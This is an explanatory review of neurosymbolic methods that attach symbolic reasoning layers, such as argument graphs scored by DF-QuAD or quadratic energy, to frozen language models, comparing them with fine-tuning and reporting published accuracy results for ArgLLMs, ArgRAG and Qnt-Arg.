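# Adding symbolic reasoning to language models without retraining them, compared with end-to-end training

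## How a language model and a symbolic procedure can share the work

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. A symbolic procedure applies fixed rules to explicit statements. Given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", a logic program derives "Socrates is mortal" the same way every time. Researchers call systems that combine the two *neurosymbolic*.

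People combine language models with symbolic procedures because the two have different weaknesses. Language models can handle ordinary prose, but they sometimes reach conclusions that contradict their own premises. A symbolic procedure with sound rules does not do that, but it needs input in a formal notation that few people can write. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, gives the example of a fair timetable, which anyone can describe in words but almost no one can define as formal constraints.

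The simplest way to build such a system is to leave the language model as its developer released it and connect it to the procedure (the symbolic layer) with prompts and ordinary code. This is a training-free pipeline. Developers can instead train the model further, either until it gives the right answer by itself or with the symbolic layer in place. A careful comparison of these options must consider what training changes and how much training a supposedly untrained model has already had.

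### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Freezing a model means making no further changes to its weights, though it still responds differently to different inputs.

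Prompting steers a language model through its input, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 either an instruction alone (zero-shot prompting) or an instruction with solved examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot prompting). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as activating knowledge that the model acquired in pre-training.

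Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on one task, usually with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Its drawbacks, according to Brown and colleagues, are that every task needs a new dataset and that the model may learn accidental patterns in that dataset that don't hold elsewhere. They also acknowledged that, until then, few-shot prompting had mostly given much worse results than the best fine-tuned models.

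Part of that gap closed when researchers got models to write out their reasoning. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce one by prompting alone. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The content of the steps seems to matter. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as without any reasoning. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote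 fluent chains that made no sense.

A chain of thought can end in a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps before it. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) reproduces an example in which the two premises imply "no" but the model concludes otherwise. Chen adds that even when the conclusion does follow, a reader cannot tell whether the model derived it from those premises. Symbolic layers are largely meant to fix these two problems.

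### What a frozen model has already learned

After pre-training, laboratories train current models further for reasoning. A user who downloads one of these models and does not retrain it gets the benefit of all that training.

Some of this training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce selected example answers, often with their reasoning written out. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a short program can score the answers by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code against test cases.

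The algorithm that recurs in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage, the quantity that drives the update, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes four answers, of which one is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how far one step can move the model. An older method, PPO, trained a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer should score; GRPO uses the group average instead. A weakness of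 the formula is that every advantage is zero when all four answers are right or all four are wrong, so the model learns nothing from that question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) therefore looks for ways to make the sampled answers more varied.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pre-trained model, with 16 answers per question, rule-based rewards and no human-written reasoning to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for the released version. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes each stage of this sequence.

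Smaller models learn to reason from larger ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest learned from worked solutions and then from GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that researchers often use in argumentation experiments, was instead trained by distillation, first on text that larger models had written and then to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. In 2022 a model of that size gained nothing from writing out its steps, but by 2025 training had made this useful.

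"Frozen" therefore has to mean unchanged for the task at hand, whatever training came before. Even the ability to call a solver comes partly from training, since laboratories now reward models for using external tools correctly. How the frozen model is run also matters. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the largest Qwen3 model scored 80.3 when it wrote a long chain of thought first and 37.7 with the same weights when that mode was off. A symbolic layer that greatly improves results without the chain of thought might add little when the model uses it.

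### Three kinds of training that are easy to confuse

Claims that a pipeline "needs no training", or that training beats it, can mean different things. One example task is deciding whether a statement is true, such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain".

End-to-end training shows the model many statements marked true or false and adjusts its weights until it outputs the right label. Any reasoning it writes along the way counts only if it leads to that label. The trained model runs without a separate procedure.

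Training through the layer also starts from labelled statements, but the model's output goes to a symbolic layer, and the training signal comes from that layer's result. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, a separate component scores them, and a formula turns the scores into a strength for the claim, which determines the GRPO reward. Training updates the model that writes the arguments and leaves the scoring component fixed. *Deep Arguing* (2026), which addresses classification tasks, uses a network of arguments built only from differentiable operations. This means that one can calculate how a tiny change in any weight would affect the final error, so the training program can pass corrections back through the network. This method limits the symbolic layer to differentiable operations, whereas GRPO needs only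 a number at the end and can in principle use any program that scores an output.

Laboratories do general reasoning training before releasing a model, using mathematics, code and similar material. The training may include no statements about Kepler or anything else in the user's task. It sounds neurosymbolic because a mechanical checker grades the exercises, and this is probably the main source of confusion. But the checker is used only during training, and the model later answers users' questions alone. After training through the layer, by contrast, the layer remains in use and computes every answer.

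A training-free pipeline built on a recent model uses a model that has already been trained in general reasoning. Its success therefore suggests at most that extra training for the task was unnecessary, not that training in general is. Even that conclusion requires comparing the pipeline with the same model fine-tuned on the task. Many studies compare their pipeline only with the same frozen model under other prompts, which shows how much the symbolic layer contributes but not how the pipeline compares with fine-tuning.

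### Three ways of joining model and procedure

In the loosest arrangement the model scores reasons and a formula combines them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use the Kepler statement as their illustration:

- The model writes one argument for the statement and rates it 0.85, then writes one against and rates it 0.70.
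- A fixed formula computes a strength of 0.75 for the statement, and because this exceeds 0.5 the system outputs "true".

The same model had answered "false" both when asked directly and when using a chain of thought. The arguments and scores form an argument graph, and the formula always gives the same result for the same graph, but the scores still come from the model. Freedman and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for this and thought it unlikely that they had seen many examples of rating arguments in training, so whether the ratings mean anything has to be tested.

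A stricter division of labour has the model translate and a solver deduce. A solver is a program that derives what follows from formal statements, or finds values that satisfy them; the translation step is called formalisation. Szeider shows a session in which a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals:

- The model writes constraints: visit each city once, start in Vienna, minimise the total distance.
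- The solver returns a route of 1,564 km and establishes that no shorter one exists.

That guarantee covers only the constraints as written. If the model leaves one out, the solver will find the best answer to the wrong problem. Chen measured the effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. A pipeline of two 7-billion-parameter models and a logic solver got 54.5% right, while one of those models using plain chain of thought got 60.6%. Both systems gathered facts in the same way and the solver made no errors of deduction, so Chen attributes the lower score to translation into logic. One premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver cannot compare. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems, but the diagnosis is more likely to still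 apply.

The remaining arrangement lets the model propose and a checker accept or reject. Here the model may guess freely, because a bad guess costs only the time it takes to test. Szeider's group used it to speed up solvers on a scheduling puzzle about golfers who play in changing groups:

- The model proposes an extra constraint that fixes every golfer's group in the second week.
- The solver tries it on small cases and discards it if it causes an error or slows the search.

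With this constraint, the solver finished in three minutes on instances it had failed to solve in ten hours. Such a constraint can also rule out valid solutions. A checker catches only the faults it tests for, and small cases don't always show that a valid solution has been lost, so the solver also keeps running on the original problem in parallel.

Practical systems often mix these arrangements. In another of Szeider's experiments, a model translated 101 constraint problems into code, ran the code, read the errors and tried again. It solved all of them, while the best fixed sequence of prompts had solved about 70%. Szeider had also clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference solutions, which may explain some of the gap if the 70% figure comes from the uncorrected set. The result still suggests that a model translates problems better when something checks its work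 along the way.

### From expert systems to prompting

The symbolic half of these systems is much older than the language model. Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace it from expert systems built out of if-then rules, through automated theorem provers, to Prolog, the logic programming language of the early 1970s. People had to write the rules and facts for all of these by hand, and the systems failed where knowledge was incomplete or came in ordinary prose. In the 2010s researchers tried to learn the missing parts by training neural networks jointly with logic. Logic Tensor Networks replaced true and false with values between 0 and 1 so that a network could learn to satisfy logical rules, and DeepProbLog used a network to supply the probabilities of facts for a logic program to reason over. Each new problem needed its own program and training. Few-shot prompting removed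 much of that work, because a general model could produce formal notation from a few examples. In 2022 Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts had models write code for an interpreter to run, and in 2023 Logic-LM and LINC had them write logical formulas for a solver. Stein and Naik (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, call this newer style neuro-symbolic prompting, to distinguish it from the older neuro-symbolic learning. They ask what role is left for specialised training, and researchers still disagree about the answer.

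## Weighing generated arguments with a fixed formula

The Kepler example comes from Argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, a system that Freedman and colleagues built to check claims with frozen models. Its symbolic layer is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can redo by hand. It is harder to tell how much the arithmetic contributes to the verdict, but the published results suggest that it often contributes less than the design implies.

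### From a claim to a verdict

An ArgLLM reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and, in reply to a separate prompt, one against it. This is depth 1. At depth 2 it also writes an argument for and against each of those two, which makes six arguments.
2. For each argument, the model states how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement it addresses. The prompt tells it to consider both whether the argument is true and whether it bears on the statement. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
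3. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the base scores into a final strength for the claim.
4. If the final strength is above 0.5 the system outputs "true", and otherwise "false". Freedman and colleagues chose this threshold because it suited the task and did not tune it.

The first two steps produce an argument graph, which consists of arguments, attack links, support links, and a function that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. No link can be both an attack and a support. The claim counts as an argument, so it also needs a base score. Users can fix that score at a neutral 0.5 or have the model rate the claim as it rates the other arguments. ArgLLMs use only tree-shaped graphs, with the claim at the root and exactly one route from each argument to the claim.

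DF-QuAD predates the language models it is now used with. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* for software that maps the options in a difficult decision and the arguments for and against each one. An earlier formula could produce sudden jumps in the result, and DF-QuAD removed them.

The formula first combines the supporters of a statement into one number, *S*, and its attackers into another, *A*. If the supporters have final strengths *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, then

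*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ),

and *A* comes from the attackers in the same way. A side with no arguments gets 0, and a side with one argument gets that argument's strength. The formula then adjusts the statement's base score *b*:

- if *S* is at least as large as *A*, the final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*);
- if *A* is larger, the final strength is *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*).

The stronger side moves the statement's score part of the way from its base value towards 1 or 0, and the larger its lead, the further the score moves. If the two sides are equal, the score stays at its base value.

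For example, suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.90. The attacking argument's score is higher by 0.05, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the system outputs "false". If a user then finds a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers its score to 0.5, the supporting argument's score is higher by 0.35. The final strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675, and the verdict changes to "true".

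At depth 2, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments, whose final strengths equal their base scores. Suppose the attacker at 0.90 is itself attacked by an argument at 0.6 and supported by one at 0.2. The first attacker's final strength falls to 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the claim's supporter stays at 0.85, the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.655, so the rebuttal changes the verdict without any user intervention.

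### The original test

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false, so that guessing would score about 50%. They used language models to turn existing question-and-answer pairs into claims, then corrected the results by hand. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions. The claims in StrategyClaim take several steps of reasoning to judge. MedClaim is based on medical licensing questions and gives the model background information to take as true.

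They ran seven models on all three datasets: Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also ran the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim. They compared each ArgLLM with three simpler ways of using the same model. In the first, they asked the model directly whether the claim was true. In the second, they asked it for a confidence rating and counted anything above 50% as "true". In the third, they had it write a chain of thought, then gave that text back to it for a final answer.

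The table gives the published accuracies, averaged over the seven models, with GPT-4o in its own column.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% | 85% |
| Confidence rating of the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 1 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 74% |
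| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 2 | 67% | 61% | 56% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, claim rated by model, depth 1 | 74% | 66% | 58% | 83% |
| ArgLLM, claim rated by model, depth 2 | 73% | 65% | 58% | 80% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have long surpassed them, so the percentages are out of date. Comparisons between methods on the same model are more likely to hold for newer models, but they also need care, because an accuracy measured on 500 claims has a margin of error of three or four points.

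ArgLLMs score slightly lower on average than chain of thought in the versions where the model also rates the claim, and about seven points lower in the versions with a neutral claim. Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought, which is fair only for the versions where the model rates the claim.

Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference to accuracy. It raised the average by about one point when the claim was given a neutral score and lowered it by about half a point when the model rated the claim. It also requires the model to write and score six arguments instead of two. These results give little reason to add the second layer, at least when the same model writes and scores every argument.

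The wording of the prompts mattered more. Before the main test, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of writing and scoring prompts on 400 other claims, using Mistral and Mixtral, and kept the best one. When the model rated the claim, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 67.5% across the combinations. A pipeline that needs no training can therefore still need labelled examples to tune its prompts.

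### How much the claim's own score decides

The gap between the neutral and rated versions is the most informative result in the table. On medical claims, GPT-4o is 85% accurate when asked directly. With arguments at depth 1, its accuracy is 74% when the claim starts at 0.5 and 83% when the model supplies the starting score. Letting the model rate the claim therefore recovers most of the accuracy that using arguments seems to lose.

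In the confidence baseline, GPT-4o rates the claim without any arguments and is right 82% of the time. Adding two arguments and a formula raises this by one point, which suggests that most of the method's accuracy comes from the model's ability to rate the claim directly. Over the seven smaller models and three datasets, the average gain is 0.3 points. The largest gains, both on TruthfulClaim, were four points for Mixtral and three for Mistral, the two models that Freedman and colleagues had used to choose the prompts.

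The arguments have so little effect because only a large gap between their scores can overturn a confident initial rating. If the model rates a claim at 0.9, the verdict stays "true" unless the attacker outscores the supporter by about 0.44 or more. For a claim rated 0.1 to become "true", the supporter needs an equally large lead. When a model gives both of its own arguments fairly high scores, as in the examples here, the gap is rarely that large. In the Kepler example, scores of 0.85 and 0.70 would have raised a neutral claim only to 0.575, not to the published 0.75. If Freedman and colleagues used DF-QuAD there too, the claim must have started at about 0.7, so the model leaned towards "true" before the formula counted any argument.

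When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the arguments alone determine the verdict. At depth 1, the claim then passes 0.5 exactly when the supporter's score is higher than the attacker's. Freedman and colleagues also tested another formula, quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths on each side and then maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. At depth 1 with a neutral claim, both formulas scored the same for every model on every dataset, because any formula that lets the stronger side win gives the same verdicts. The choice of formula can matter only when there are more arguments or the claim starts away from 0.5, and even then the differences were small.

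Later work found the same dependence on the claim's score. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had two or three small models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini score them, using claims from the same three datasets. Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, far more than any other choice they tested, while the number of argument layers changed it by about one point. When all three small models wrote arguments and the claim was given a neutral starting score, the best versions scored 72%, 70% and 58% on the three datasets. GPT-4o mini scored 80%, 79% and 76% when asked about the claims directly. With the claim rated and two layers of arguments, the system reached 84%, 80% and 73%. This beat GPT-4o mini alone on two of the three datasets, so arguments may help when they come from several models. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM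 decision-making* (2026) reports a similar effect on debate questions, where a related method drops from 78.4% to 74.8% when the starting score is neutral.

Designers therefore have to trade accuracy against explanation. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the arguments fully account for the verdict, but the verdict is wrong more often. Having the model rate the claim recovers the accuracy but adds a number that no argument explains. Users can still see that number in the graph and check the arithmetic, but a user who asks why the system returned "true" may learn mainly that the model gave the claim 0.9. Freedman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could improve how models write and score arguments, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* takes that approach while keeping the claim at 0.5.

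### Where the base scores come from

Asking a model for a percentage is a crude way to measure the strength of an argument, because models can be overconfident about text they wrote themselves. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested whether more elaborate methods do better. They compared the plain request with three methods that generate ten versions of a text and measure how well they agree:

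- Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and measures how widely they scatter across the groups.
- Eccentricity computes how far the versions lie from their common centre.
- LUQ uses a second model to judge whether the versions imply or contradict one another.

Zhou and colleagues changed only the source of the ArgLLM's argument scores. They tested 36 configurations, combining three models, the same three datasets, both depths and both ways of scoring the claim. The plain request was the most accurate method in 25 configurations and never significantly worse than the best in the other 11. LUQ came first in ten, including one tie. The plain request also takes much less computation, since it needs neither ten versions nor a second model.

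Zhou and colleagues think that agreement is harder to measure in long, contentious texts than in short factual answers. Agreement may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model that has learned a common misconception could repeat it in all ten versions without making the argument any better. They acknowledge that their comparison was somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods. The raw outputs did not fall between 0 and 1, so they sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups over that range, which probably added noise. They also used small models and ran each configuration only once.

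Their results also suggest that the claim's own score matters. With Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim at depth 1 and a neutral claim, semantic entropy gave 51.6%, which is close to guessing, while the plain request gave 68.2%. When the model also rated the claim, semantic entropy rose to 74.6%, compared with 73.2% for the plain request. Argument scores that were of little use on their own did no visible harm once the claim was rated, so a test that uses rated claims may reveal little about whether a scoring method works.

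A final strength is also not a reliable probability that the claim is true. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the final strength and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. On StrategyClaim, with a rated claim, depth 1 and the plain request, Llama 3.1 scored 0.324 even though 60% of its verdicts were right, because its strengths were too extreme for how often it was wrong. GPT-4o mini scored a much better 0.135 on TruthfulClaim, so the problem depends on the model and the task.

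Zhou and colleagues also corrected the original prompt for writing arguments, which mistakenly asked for an argument only if there was some chance that the claim was true, even when the argument was supposed to attack the claim. The model could therefore omit the attacking argument when it rated a claim as certainly false. The correction seems to have changed little, since GPT-4o mini's accuracy with the new prompt stayed within about two points of the original results in every setting.

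### What a user can change, and with what effect

As well as accuracy, Freedman and colleagues wanted users to be able to dispute a verdict and know how their objection would affect it. A user can argue with an ordinary chat model, but nothing guarantees that its answer will change in the intended direction.

To state the guarantee they sort arguments by their effect on the claim. An argument is *pro* if the route from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. A direct supporter is pro because its route contains no attacks. An argument that attacks an attacker is also pro, because its route contains two. They then define two properties:

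- **Base score contestability.** Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability.** Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties, which can be proved by following a change along the path from an argument to the claim. Raising an argument's base score cannot lower its final strength. The next argument on the path can then only get stronger or stay the same if the first supports it, and only get weaker or stay the same if the first attacks it. Each attack therefore reverses the direction of the change, and an even number of attacks restores it. Adding a new argument is equivalent to raising its score from 0, since an argument with a strength of 0 has no effect.

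The proof requires each argument to have a single route to the claim. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, explain that the direction of an argument's effect can become unpredictable when it reaches the claim by several routes, because it may help the claim along one and harm it along another. ArgLLMs avoid this by using only trees, but a fact that bears on several arguments then has to appear as several arguments, and a user who corrects one copy leaves the others unchanged.

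"Never lowers" also allows for no change. If a claim has a supporter with a strength of 1, *S* is already 1, so adding another supporter doesn't change it. Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require the strength to change, with an exception at the top of the scale. *ARGORA* (2026), a related system, avoids the problem by keeping every base score strictly between 0 and 1. It also averages three ratings, for relevance, evidence and logic, because extreme scores can outweigh the rest of the graph.

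Even when the strength moves, it may not move far enough to change the verdict. Suppose the model rates a claim at 0.2, with a supporter at 0.3 and an attacker at 0.9. The final strength is 0.08. If a user shows that the attacker, the only argument against the claim, is worthless and sets it to 0, the strength rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the system still outputs "false". To change the verdict, the user would have to add support or dispute the model's rating of the claim, which comes without any reasons they could challenge.

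Researchers have studied which results a user can reach by changing base scores or weights. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, search for changes to a chosen set of base scores that would put arguments in a desired order of strength, and they show that such changes exist only in some cases. For graphs with weighted links, Yin and colleagues prove that a user who changes the weights can reach every strength within one unbroken range and none outside it. Tools built on this work could at least warn a user when a change they are considering cannot alter the verdict.

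The guarantee also holds when the user is wrong. Lowering the score of a sound attacking argument raises the claim's strength just as reliably as lowering the score of a fallacious one. In a real example from Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral had wrongly judged a StrategyClaim statement false, and cutting the attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because of its faulty reasoning corrected the verdict. But they chose that example knowing the answer, and their experiments measured only the system's verdicts before anyone contested them. They left studies with human users to later work, so their results don't show whether people who don't know the answer would improve the verdicts or make them worse.

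A correction also applies only to the claim at hand. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) point out in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* that such a correction leaves the decision logic unchanged, so the system can repeat the same mistake on the next case.

### The interactive version

Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, turned the method into a public web application. A user types in a question with two possible answers, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and sees the argument graph with the scores on it. They can then

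- move a slider to change the base score of an argument;
- add a supporter or an attacker to any argument;
- type information into a chat window, which the system can turn into arguments and attach where they belong;
- upload PDF documents for the model to draw on when it writes its arguments.

The application recomputes the verdict after each change. Users can also choose the depth, one of three formulas, and up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. The designers kept the two-layer limit to avoid overloading users. The application works only with OpenAI's models and serves one user at a time.

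Generating more arguments per side gives users more to read and dispute, but it weakens their control over the verdict. DF-QuAD pushes each side's total towards 1 as arguments accumulate, so each objection has less effect. Suppose a neutral claim has four supporters at 0.7 and four attackers at 0.6. The totals are about 0.992 and 0.974, and the claim ends at 0.509. With one argument per side at the same scores, it would end at 0.55. If the user lowers one of the four supporters from 0.7 to 0.2, the claim falls only to 0.502 and the verdict stays "true". With one argument per side, the same change would lower the claim to 0.3 and reverse the verdict.

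## Building argument graphs from debates, retrieved evidence and clinical guidelines

An ArgLLM writes its arguments from what the model learned in training, but the arguments often already exist in a debate transcript, a set of search results or a medical guideline. Researchers have built argument graphs from all three. In its designers' tests, one system for search results made large gains over a frozen model that reads the same passages directly. In a later independent comparison on debates and search results, the published argument methods were less accurate than direct reading, and redesigned versions beat direct reading only by small margins. An advantage of graphs built from guidelines is that developers build them once, so a user's correction can apply to every later case.

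### From retrieved passages to a graph

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages that resemble the question, and the model reads them before it answers. Passages that resemble the question can still be irrelevant or wrong, and they may contradict one another. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, leave the weighing of the passages to a formula:

1. The search program retrieves five or ten passages. Each becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5, and the claim also starts at 0.5.
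2. The model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones.
3. In one further prompt, the model lists pairs of passages that support or contradict each other. These links run in both directions.
4. The quadratic energy formula computes the final strengths, and the system outputs "true" if the claim reaches at least 0.5.

If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system asks it about the claim directly.

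For an argument with base score *b*, let *E* be the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths, and let *h*(*x*) = *x*² / (1 + *x*²). The formula sets the argument's final strength to *b* + (1 − *b*)*h*(*E*) if *E* is positive and *b* − *b* *h*(*E*) if it is negative. Because linked passages affect each other, the program starts every argument at its base score and adjusts all the strengths together in small steps until they stop changing.

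Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. One passage supports it by describing how caffeine speeds up reactions, and a second by reporting studies of attention. A third contradicts it, citing some research that finds no improvement in reaction time. Two more, about dementia and antioxidants, are irrelevant. The supporting passages end at 0.52 and 0.61 and the contradicting one at 0.39, so *E* is 0.74 and the claim ends at about 0.67. A user who trusts the studies behind the third passage more than those behind the first might change the third's base score to 0.9 and the first's to 0.1. The claim then falls to 0.46 and the verdict becomes "false". Users can also change a label, for example from "contradicts" to "irrelevant".

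These corrections have a weaker guarantee in ArgRAG than in the tree-shaped graphs that Freedman and colleagues use, because a passage in ArgRAG can affect the claim both directly and through the passages it is linked to.

The links between passages distinguish ArgRAG from a vote. Without them, every passage stays at 0.5, and ArgRAG labels the claim true whenever it has at least as many supporters as attackers. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) similarly notes that a version adapted to questions with several possible answers always returns the answer with the most votes. When Zhu and colleagues removed the links, accuracy fell, particularly on political claims with conflicting evidence, but the results also varied less with the wording of the prompts. Using the search program's similarity scores as base scores did worse than giving every passage a base score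 of 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also tested it on RAGuard, which pairs statements by US presidential candidates with Reddit discussions. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG was right on 89.8% of the health claims and 80.4% of the political ones. The same model scored 67.0% and 71.6% when it read the passages and answered directly, and 83.8% and 72.5% when it answered without them.

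Those last figures make ArgRAG's gain over direct reading less impressive, because the retrieved passages had made direct reading worse. The gain over using no passages is a better measure. It was 6 and 8 points here, but only 1 and 4 points with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### When reading the passages helps

Bochen Han, Anshu Xiong and Mingyang Ma independently tested ArgRAG and ArgLLM in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (November 2026), though they were also promoting two methods of their own. Their main model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its long reasoning mode switched off.

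On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the model's accuracy rose from 68.00% to 78.00% when it read ten passages directly. ArgRAG, given the same passages, scored 62.31%, lower than the model with no passages. It also scored below direct reading on the other two fact-checking sets, by about 10 points on CONFACT and 3.5 on DeepFact-Bench. The AVeriTeC percentages suggest a test of only about 200 claims, but the gap of nearly 16 points between ArgRAG and direct reading is too large to be due to chance.

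This is probably because ArgRAG discards most of what a passage contains. A precise official record and a vague remark enter the graph with the same score, 0.5, while a model that reads them side by side can tell them apart. Having a model score the passages raised ArgRAG's accuracy on AVeriTeC to 65.83%, and a version with weighted links reached 68.84%, but both remained well below direct reading. The choice of model probably matters too, since a model that handles contradictory passages well leaves fewer errors for the formula to correct.

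### Repairing the method for debates

Most of the comparison uses 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates. The model had to judge, for example, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, whether a reply to an opinion posted online changed the poster's mind, or whether Wikipedia's editors decided to delete an article. Han and colleagues removed announcements of the result from the transcripts.

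| Method | Accuracy over all debates |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 65.69% |
| Vote among arguments written for each speaker | 71.82% |
| Direct question | 74.38% |
| Chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Separate decision model, asked directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 78.41% |

The decision model in the table, Perplexity Decider, returns a probability for each answer in a fixed set instead of writing text. Qnt-Arg, the redesigned method, keeps the DF-QuAD formula from ArgLLMs but changes its inputs.

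The most important change is the source of the arguments. An ArgLLM generates one argument on each side, regardless of what the participants said. Qnt-Arg prompts the model with the whole transcript and one speaker's statements to write an argument from that speaker's perspective. The model also classifies the argument as supporting or attacking the proposed outcome. At depth 2, the model writes two more arguments for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking something in the first layer.

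Qnt-Arg also scores an argument's accuracy separately from its link to the outcome, whereas an ArgLLM combines both in one number. For example, a lawyer's remark might score 0.9 for accuracy but only 0.2 for its bearing on who wins. The formula multiplies the two scores, so the remark counts for 0.18. The claim's starting score is the decision model's prediction instead of 0.5.

Han and colleagues removed the last two changes separately and together, which makes it possible to estimate what each contributes at depth 2:

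- ArgLLM, with a neutral claim and combined scores, gets 64.64%.
- Qnt-Arg with the same two settings gets 72.37%. The arguments tied to speakers probably account for most of this gain, but Qnt-Arg also uses different prompts and, in a debate with more than two speakers, more arguments.
- Separate scores for arguments and links raise accuracy to 74.75%.
- Starting from the decision model's prediction raises it to 78.41%.

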